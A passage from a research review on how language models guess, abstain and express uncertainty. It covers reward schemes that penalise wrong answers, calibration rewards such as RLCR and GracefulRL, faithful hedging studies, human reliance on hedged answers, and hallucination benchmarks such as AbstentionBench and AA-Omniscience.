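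|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised the net score every time, even though nobody had told the models about the penalty. Penalising errors was therefore enough to reverse the incentive in this test. Telling the models the rule helped further, because they adjusted to it. For example, GPT-5's net score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

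The safeguard also raised scores when the stated rule had no penalty, but this result is less informative because the model could not abstain. The experimenters had it choose the better of its two answers instead. Without the safeguard, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points they still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had always abstained.

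Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model could do well on these tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. Grading each answer as right, wrong or an abstention also leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "possibly Lund". Another objection is that the problem will disappear as models become more knowledgeable. OpenAI replies that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some real questions have no available answer. Models will therefore still have some reason to abstain, though OpenAI's reply doesn't show how often this will matter.

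### Changing the reward

Reinforcement learning gives a more direct test of the incentive, because the experimenter sets the reward. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with two rules. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining earned −3 under one rule and 0 under the other. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward for giving it is

$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3$$

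| Probability of being right | Expected reward for answering | Best choice if abstaining earns −3 | Best choice if abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.75 | Answer | Abstain |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | Answer | Abstain |
| 0.60 | 0 | Answer | Either |
| 0.80 | +1.00 | Answer | Answer |

When abstaining earns −3, the same as a wrong answer, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Right-or-wrong grading creates the same incentive. When abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only if $p$ is above 0.6. Dividing the rewards by 2 gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1.5 for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a threshold of 0.6.

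The trained models behaved broadly as this predicts. On both multiple-choice questions and short-answer trivia, they favoured the right answer when questions were familiar. As questions became less familiar, models trained with −3 for abstaining increasingly guessed, and those trained with 0 increasingly abstained. The results don't show whether the change came at a 0.6 chance of being right, because the experimenters arranged questions by how unfamiliar they were to the base model, not by the trained model's chance of being right. Both kinds of model started from versions already fine-tuned to abstain on half of the multiple-choice questions and 40% of the trivia. A model that never abstains during training can't be rewarded for abstaining.

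For longer answers, developers often can't check every claim during training, so they use a reward model, a second model that predicts the reward. This model can also misjudge unfamiliar claims, and if it overrates them, it teaches the first model to invent more. Kang and colleagues compared two reward models built on Llama 2 7B. One learned from marked answers written by GPT-3.5, which included true claims that Llama couldn't have verified, so it learned to score unfamiliar claims highly. The other learned from marked answers written by Llama itself. The unfamiliar claims in those answers were mostly false, so it learned to give such claims low scores.

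| Task | True claims, fine-tuning only | True claims, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | True claims, reward model trained on Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two reinforcement-trained models made about the same number of true claims, so the better reward model mainly reduced the number of false ones. It also led to plainer answers. For example, the fine-tuned model's answer placed the story of the film *The Whales of August* in an invented town, while the reinforcement-trained one wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

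### What reasoning training does to abstention

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers usually train them with rewards for right final answers to mathematics and programming problems. The reward is often 1 for success and 0 for anything else, including declining to answer. This could explain why such training lowered abstention recall in tests by Kirichenko and colleagues.

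*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined how reasoning models respond to mathematics problems that have no solution. Most of its evidence comes from problems in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025), which also found that reasoning models were less likely to abstain. These are real problems altered to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a key number. In the main test, the prompt told five models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems.

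The models sometimes failed by assuming a missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. At other times they kept returning to the missing information until they ran out of space, without giving an answer.

Liu and colleagues argue that the models often recognised the flaw but did not act on it. When the researchers interrupted the endless attempts and demanded an answer, the models correctly abstained at some point on more than half of those problems. Linear probes on the hidden activations could separate answerable from unanswerable problems, mostly with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. However, the probes were trained on the same kinds of altered problem, so they may partly detect signs of the editing. The models could usually explain what was wrong when asked why a problem was unanswerable, but that question already reveals that the problem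 is unanswerable.

They then monitored the activations during reasoning and intervened to encourage abstention when a model seemed to have noticed the flaw:

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems, before | After | Accuracy on answerable problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
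| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Abstention rose substantially with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the models had a usable signal. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the failures, because there is no comparison with the same models before reasoning training. The three R1-Distill models also learned mainly by imitating a larger reasoning model, rather than through reinforcement learning.

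Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, followed four openly available model families through their later training. When models learned from pairs of better and worse answers, their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, with almost no change in accuracy. Most of this rise probably came from the models' probabilities becoming more extreme overall, because after a single correction to their spread, calibration error was nearly the same as before this training.

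### Rewards for honest confidence

One remedy is to reward accurate confidence along with right answers. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a method by Damani and colleagues, the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r=y-(y-q)^2$$

The part subtracted is the Brier score for that answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that highest value is $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. If it has a 50% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.25 when it says 50% and 0.09 when it says 90%. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the average would be 0.5 whatever confidence it stated.

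RLCR doesn't teach the model to abstain, so a developer has to choose a confidence cutoff and withhold any answer that falls below it. This brings back the problem that a cutoff may not suit new kinds of question.

### Three-valued rewards and failing gracefully

A more direct remedy is to reward abstention more than a wrong answer but less than a right one. TruthRL and reinforced hesitation do this, and Abstain-R1 also uses reinforcement learning to train abstention. This rule resembles the one in Kang and colleagues' second experiment, but it can fail badly in practice.

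Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, studied a reward of 1 for success, $c$ for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they trained on mathematics with $c=0.4$ ended up abstaining on every training problem. In a small maze task, where the fallback was a safe square, the system ended up always using the fallback at every value of $c$ they tried from 0.3 upwards, but almost never used it at $c=0.1$.

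The decision rule assumes a fixed chance of success, but training is supposed to raise that chance. A model that solves 20% of its problems gets an average reward of 0.2 for trying and 0.4 for abstaining, so it does better in the short term by abstaining. But if it stops trying, it can't learn to solve more. The habit also becomes hard to reverse, because these training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and strengthen the ones with above-average rewards. If the model abstains every time, all the attempts get the same reward and none is strengthened.

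Arora and colleagues therefore replaced the average reward with a different objective, which they call GracefulRL:

$$J=(1-c)\log P(\text{success})+c\,\log\bigl(1-P(\text{error})\bigr)$$

The logarithm makes rare successes valuable. If a model with $c=0.4$ succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise abstains, raising its success rate to 2% adds only 0.006 to the average reward but 0.42 to $J$.

The objective also changes how often a model should attempt a problem. If its attempts succeed with probability $p$, then $J$ is highest when the model attempts the problem a fraction $(1-c)/(1-p)$ of the time, or always if $p$ is at least $c$. With $c=0.8$, a model should still attempt a problem 22% of the time even if only one attempt in ten would succeed. The model therefore continues to train on hard problems, but it also makes some guesses that the original reward would discourage.

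For mathematics, GracefulRL trained one model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers to 79.1% of problems at the least cautious level and 8.9% at the most cautious. The share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At the most cautious level, the model abstained on most of the problems it had previously got wrong, but at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. Across the range of caution levels, GracefulRL solved more problems with fewer errors than RLCR with a cutoff.

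Some of this caution carried over to other subjects. On *AbstentionBench*, which covers medicine, history and other fields that were not in the training, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions, rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. A standard Qwen3 assistant of the same size scored 0.590, so the benefit depends on choosing a cautious instruction. The test also used the same instructions as the training, so it does not show that the model would respond well to new wording.

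A fallback can raise the success rate when a task has many steps. In Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, a model trained with $c=0.5$ completed 77.4% of puzzles and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained only to succeed completed 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%, mostly late in the game, when it had nothing to gain from a safe move. Arora and colleagues have not tested the method on coding agents or long tasks.

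### Do models follow a stated rule?

Kalai and colleagues' proposal works as intended only if models compare their chance of being right with the stated threshold. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and on several others with up to 32 billion. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, with or without an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". These are the shares of 500 trivia questions on which the models abstained:

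| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.75 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | Extra line, t = 0.5 | Extra line, t = 0.75 | Extra line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

The extra line greatly increased abstention, but the threshold had almost no effect. With the rule alone, the 12 models even abstained slightly less as the penalty for errors rose. Asking the models to say "I don't know" when appropriate, without giving a threshold, produced 55% abstention. A developer who saw 91% abstention at a threshold of 0.75 might think the model was following the rule, when it was mostly responding to the extra line.

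A model could fail to follow the rule because it misjudges its chance of being right. With the extra line, most decisions would make sense if the models estimated that nearly all their answers had less than a 50% chance of being right. Moon therefore showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means a sharp change at the threshold and 0 means no change, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but how often it abstained on ordinary questions still hardly changed with the threshold.

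A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon corrected each model's P(True) using questions with known answers, and gave the model's answer only if the corrected value exceeded $t$. This system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it clearly scored better than the models did with the extra line. But when the correction was based on one set of trivia questions and the system was tested on another set about more obscure subjects, it scored worse at 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining.

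Training a model to follow the threshold worked only in part. Moon fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, which was not one of its training thresholds. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer 93% of questions at 0.75.

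Moon fine-tuned one main model, so reinforcement learning or larger models may do better. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. The evidence from reinforced hesitation is mixed. Moon reports that when Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained a single model with several penalties, it responded only weakly to the penalty in its prompt. When they trained a separate model for each penalty, those models beat an external threshold at high penalties.

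## How models word their uncertainty and how people respond

A model with a good internal estimate of its chance of being right can still express the wrong amount of confidence. Suppose a model would name Lund as the botanist Torvand's university six times out of ten. When it picks Lund, it may write "She studied at Lund", just as it would if it named Lund every time. To write "She probably studied at Lund", it must have learned to match its wording to its uncertainty. Human text doesn't reliably teach this, because people also hedge for other reasons, such as politeness. Even a well-chosen phrase can mislead a reader who takes "probably" to mean "almost certainly".

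### Early attempts

A model is linguistically calibrated if it sounds confident when it is likely to be right and doubtful when it is likely to be wrong. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters trained mainly on Reddit discussions. It got about 5% of trivia questions right, but people who read its answers judged more than a quarter of them to be confident. Its settings required at least 20 tokens per reply, so it couldn't reply with just "I don't know".

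They then trained a separate predictor to estimate, from BlenderBot's internal activations, the probability that each answer was right. If the estimate was above 37.5%, a modified BlenderBot rewrote the answer to sound confident; otherwise, it rewrote the answer to sound doubtful. For example, the original BlenderBot said that a garron, a small horse, is a type of lizard, and the modified version's answer began "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard."

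| | Original chatbot | Steered chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers, out of 3,793 | 1,062 | 72 |
| Share of confident answers that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |

Confidence became a better guide to correctness, but the number of confident, correct answers fell from about 145 to 28. That trade-off is reasonable for a chatbot that is nearly always wrong. The predictor did almost as well when given only the question, so it may mostly have learned which questions were hard.

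Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained the model itself to state its confidence, which researchers call verbalised confidence. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each followed by GPT-3's answer and a confidence level. The level was GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem, so an easy sum could get a low label if similar sums were hard. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

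| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the fine-tuned model | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens, without fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, with fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number every time, chosen on the training problems | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Of the four measures of confidence, the stated number did best on questions with several right answers, but on multiplication and division it was no better than always giving the same confidence. Even its error of 0.220 on the questions with several right answers was only slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. GPT-3 was right on a median of 21% of the training problems but 65% of the questions with several right answers, and the fine-tuned model's confidence stayed too low on the latter. Later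 methods of estimating confidence had the same trouble with new kinds of question.

### What newer models do

By 2023, chatbots were much more accurate but still seldom expressed doubt unless asked. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave exam questions to nine models from that period, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When prompts asked for an explanation, a level of certainty or both, 20% of replies expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The answers that sounded certain were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for the doubtful ones, so certain wording was a sign of higher accuracy but not a reliable one.

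Some newer models do better when they have to give a number. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Only GPT-5 was fairly well calibrated. It was right 82% to 84% of the time, and its average stated confidence was slightly lower. But users seldom ask for a percentage, so the wording of ordinary replies still matters.

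### Faithful uncertainty

Matching words to accuracy requires a model to know when it is wrong, which is hard. A less demanding aim is for the wording to match how much the model's own answers vary. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score a reply that makes $n$ claims as follows:

$$F=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert D_i-C_i\rvert$$

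$C_i$ is the model's confidence in claim $i$, measured as the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict it. $D_i$ is the claim's decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign it from the wording alone. Another language model estimates $D_i$, and its estimates broadly agree with a survey of how people interpret such wording.

If 60% of the further answers agree with Lund, then "She studied at Lund" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6. "She likely studied at Lund" scores 0.95 if readers take "likely" to mean 65%. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so if the model names Leiden every time, a plain "Leiden" scores 1 even though it's wrong.

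To compare models, Yona and colleagues average the scores within each of ten confidence bands and then average the bands. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, which they treat as the baseline. However, a model that worded every claim as a 50% chance would score 0.75, even though readers could not use its hedges to judge which claims were more likely to be right. A score of 0.7 is therefore weaker evidence of faithful wording than the 0.5 baseline suggests.

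Two later projects tried to raise the score. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, used a prompt that describes an assistant with a keen awareness of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used fine-tuning:

1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. For each answer, measure how often the others contradict it.
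3. Add a phrase that people associate with that level of confidence, such as "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% or "very likely" for 80–90%.
4. Fine-tune the model on the hedged answers.

All three groups used PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects:

| Study | Model | No request to hedge | Simple request | Special method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.58 | – |
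| Yona and colleagues | Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.70 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Eikema and colleagues | Olmo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. For example, *MetaFaith* gives Olmo 2 13B only 0.32 when the model isn't asked to hedge, probably because the prompts and judging differed.

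The *MetaFaith* prompts helped across 10 datasets and largely preserved accuracy. Most of the gain came from the examples of hedges, since GPT-4o mini still scored 0.68 to 0.69 when the experimenters kept them but removed the description of self-awareness. Some of the gain may just reflect more hedging. A prompting method designed to make confidence match accuracy lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.21, which suggests that this aim can conflict with that of *MetaFaith*.

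The fine-tuned Olmo model did nearly as well on two other sets of questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The method can produce strange replies when confidence is low. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. This may accurately reflect the model's low confidence, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know who the director was, and an abstention would be clearer.

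### Does a phrase keep its meaning?

A model could use "perhaps" in its own way and still be informative if it always used the word at about the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They calculated each model's average confidence when it used a given phrase, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence when it used the phrase elsewhere.

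| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 |

A user who has learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question could therefore be quite wrong about what it indicates on another. Gemini's smaller errors are less reassuring than they look because its phrases all had similar average confidence. Much of the apparent consistency in how most models ranked their phrases across datasets came from counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When this was left out, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

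Reasoning models write much longer text, which gives them more places to express doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the wording of each reasoning step and found that reasoning training alone did not make the wording more faithful. Prompts that had worked on ordinary models, including one from *MetaFaith*, mostly failed. The results also depended on how confidence was measured. On one set of expert questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had an average confidence of 0.82, 0.61 or 0.70, depending on the method, and got 11% of the answers right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite two other studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better, so the evidence is mixed.

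### How human preferences can remove hedges

Developers often train assistants on people's choices between pairs of answers, either directly or through a reward model. If people prefer "Torvand studied in Lund" to "I think Torvand studied in Lund", this training teaches the model to drop the hedge even when it is unsure. A rater who can't check the answer can't tell whether the hedge was honest.

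Zhou and colleagues compared base models, fine-tuned models, reward models and the preference data to find the source of overconfidence. They concluded that training on human feedback was a key cause, and that the people who chose the preferred responses were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Unlike right-or-wrong grading, this bias can penalise a hedge even when the answer is correct.

The *MetaFaith* results suggest that preference training isn't the only cause. When not asked to hedge, Tulu 3 8B scored poorly both before and after this training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, averaging 0.40 each time.

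People may also prefer appropriate hedges. Human judges preferred answers from *MetaFaith* prompts to answers from prompts that simply asked the model to express uncertainty 83% of the time. Both kinds of prompt asked for hedges, so this doesn't show that people prefer hedged answers to plain ones.

### What people do with a hedge

Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people difficult questions about capital cities. An AI character called Marvin gave only the start of an answer, such as "I think it's...", and participants chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it sounded doubtful. They also relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." nearly 90% of the time, so leaving out expressions of uncertainty has much the same effect as expressing certainty.

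In a longer version, groups of 25 played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. For one group, Marvin sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. That group scored lower than the group with a well-calibrated Marvin, and its scores stayed lower in the later rounds, when Marvin's wording had become reliable again. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a few confident errors can lead people to make worse use of later answers.

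The wording of a hedge may also matter. Chen and colleagues describe a preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) with 404 participants. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to agree with the system and improved their accuracy on the task. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This is modest evidence that first-person hedges have a stronger effect, since a significant result for one form and a non-significant result for the other don't establish a difference between them.

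### When people stop saying "I don't know"

An assistant's answer can also affect whether people admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to AI advice, which was almost always wrong because the experimenters had chosen questions that the model got wrong.

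In experiment 1a, participants could consult a live model. The model sometimes failed to respond, so experiment 1b used wrong answers prepared in advance. In experiments 2 to 4, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In experiment 4, participants saw the advice without asking for it.

| Experiment | Participants | Money at stake | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
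|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 in all | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 in all | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 in all | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In experiment 2, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% when no money was at stake, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Even without AI, fewer people declined to answer in that experiment, perhaps because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess. Experiment 3 therefore dropped the ratings and reminded people of the money before every question.

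The payments match the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for models, with the threshold set at 0.5. They had a modest effect on people. In experiment 2, participants with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their rate of right answers with AI rose from 10% to 17%. None of the three experiments supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of money on whether people declined to answer.

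They argue that sensible delegation can't explain the fall in "I don't know" answers, because the advice was usually wrong. This is too strong, since a participant who expected the AI to be right, as assistants often are, had a good reason to answer. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got the same questions right, apart from the hardest one. The experiments do show how readily people turn an AI's wrong answer into a confident answer of their own. But they did not compare plain advice with hedged advice, so we don't know whether an "I'm not sure" from the AI would have made people more willing to say the same.

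### How much should a model hedge?

Hedging has drawbacks. Most of Marvin's users looked up an answer when it sounded doubtful, so a needless hedge on a right answer wastes their time. When Marvin sounded doubtful about five right answers, scores fell in those rounds. Constant hedging can also make an assistant seem incompetent and interrupt work such as coding or writing. And if every answer comes with the same warning, readers can't use it to decide what to check.

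Yona, Geva and Matias agree that uniform hedging is useless, but defend hedges that reflect the model's doubt about each answer. They exclude creative work, where invention is welcome, and suggest that a longer reply can flag doubt about a single date or line of code and state the rest plainly.

They also argue that abstaining, the alternative, loses more right answers than it might seem. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% by abstaining meant losing 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues. A model that hedged could keep the right answers lost by abstaining and mark them as uncertain.

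This is a good argument for hedging when a user can check the answer, but it relies partly on redefining hallucination. Yona, Geva and Matias count only confident errors as hallucinations, so adding "possibly" to a false statement removes it from the count without making it true. The benefit also depends on whether the reader checks the answer. Looking something up carried no penalty in the game with Marvin, but a busy user may skip the check and act on the guess.

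It is still unclear whether people would learn to ignore even accurate hedges. The 50-round game gave feedback after every answer and lasted a single session, so it can't show what happens after months of use, when people seldom find out which answers were wrong.

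## How often current models admit that they do not know

As of December 2026, the leading model correctly answers about four-fifths of a deliberately hard set of factual questions. Another model almost never gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, but no model does both. How readily a model abstains also varies widely between tests, partly because the tests measure different things.

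### What to measure

When every question has an answer, researchers can sort a model's replies into correct ($c$), partly correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstentions ($a$). Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, calculate three figures from these counts:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

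One of their questions is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the penalty Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 0.5.

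These figures can conflict sharply. The table calculates them from the results that Kalai and colleagues reported for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. Neither model received any instruction about guessing. The last column shows the figures for an imaginary program that answers "I don't know" to every question.

| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.6% | 16.0% | 0% |
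| Share of given answers that were right | 21.1% | 43.5% | – |
| Hallucination rate | 96.7% | 24.8% | 0% |
| Net score | −56.2 | −4.8 | 0 |

The program that knows nothing has the best hallucination rate and the best net score. Accuracy favours models that guess, while models that decline to answer do better on hallucination rate. The net score balances the two only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The hallucination rate also compares models on different questions, because it covers only those each model did not answer correctly, and a model that knows more is left with harder ones.

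Tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions need to measure both the recall and the precision of a model's abstentions. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions of each kind. A cautious model that abstains on 90 of the unanswerable questions and 60 of the answerable ones has a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%. A bolder model that abstains on 40 of the unanswerable questions and 2 of the answerable ones has a recall of 40% and a precision of 95%.

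The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. The cautious model scores 0.72 and the bold one 0.56. But a model that abstained on every question would score 0.67, so a respectable F1 score doesn't prove that a model can tell the two kinds of question apart.

### AbstentionBench

The broadest test of unanswerable questions is still *AbstentionBench*, from 2025. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 datasets and kept 16, then added four sets of mathematics and science problems. They made three of those four themselves by taking ordinary problems and deleting everything before the final question. The 20 sets supply more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in six categories. A small Llama model judged whether each reply was an abstention.

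Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model led on every set. Size made almost no difference to average recall, which was about the same for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. This isn't very surprising for questions with missing details, because knowing more about prednisone doesn't help a model notice that a question about a dog's dose leaves out the dog's weight. On questions whose answers had changed since training, the more accurate models tended to abstain less.

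Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, including on mathematics and science, where they were otherwise more accurate. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention recall stayed the same or fell. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Because each pair shares the same pretraining, the comparison is better evidence that reasoning training reduces abstention than a test of reasoning models alone. However, there were only two pairs, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

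A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that described when to abstain raised recall in both kinds of model, with little loss of precision. But all the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

### Hard factual questions in 2025 and 2026

*AA-Omniscience*, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, is more up to date. At launch it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues used leading models' answers to keep the set hard. Models can't search the web and are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. They may therefore abstain more often on this test than in an ordinary chat.

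In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. The table compares four of those models with the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, whose figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The shares of wrong answers, Fable's hallucination rate and the net scores of the middle three models are calculated from the published figures.

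| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | About 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

Fable, the leading model, has a net score 12 points below its accuracy, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to give the right answer to 21%. About 57% of those failures (12 divided by 21), or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding, were wrong answers rather than abstentions, even though the model was told to abstain when unsure.

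That rate is no better than Claude Opus 4.1's 48% a year earlier, though it comes from a much smaller and presumably harder group of missed questions. Fable's users would still see far fewer errors. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about one in eight of Fable's answers was wrong, compared with nearly half of Opus 4.1's. The improvement came mainly from Fable knowing more, with no sign in these figures that it became more willing to abstain.

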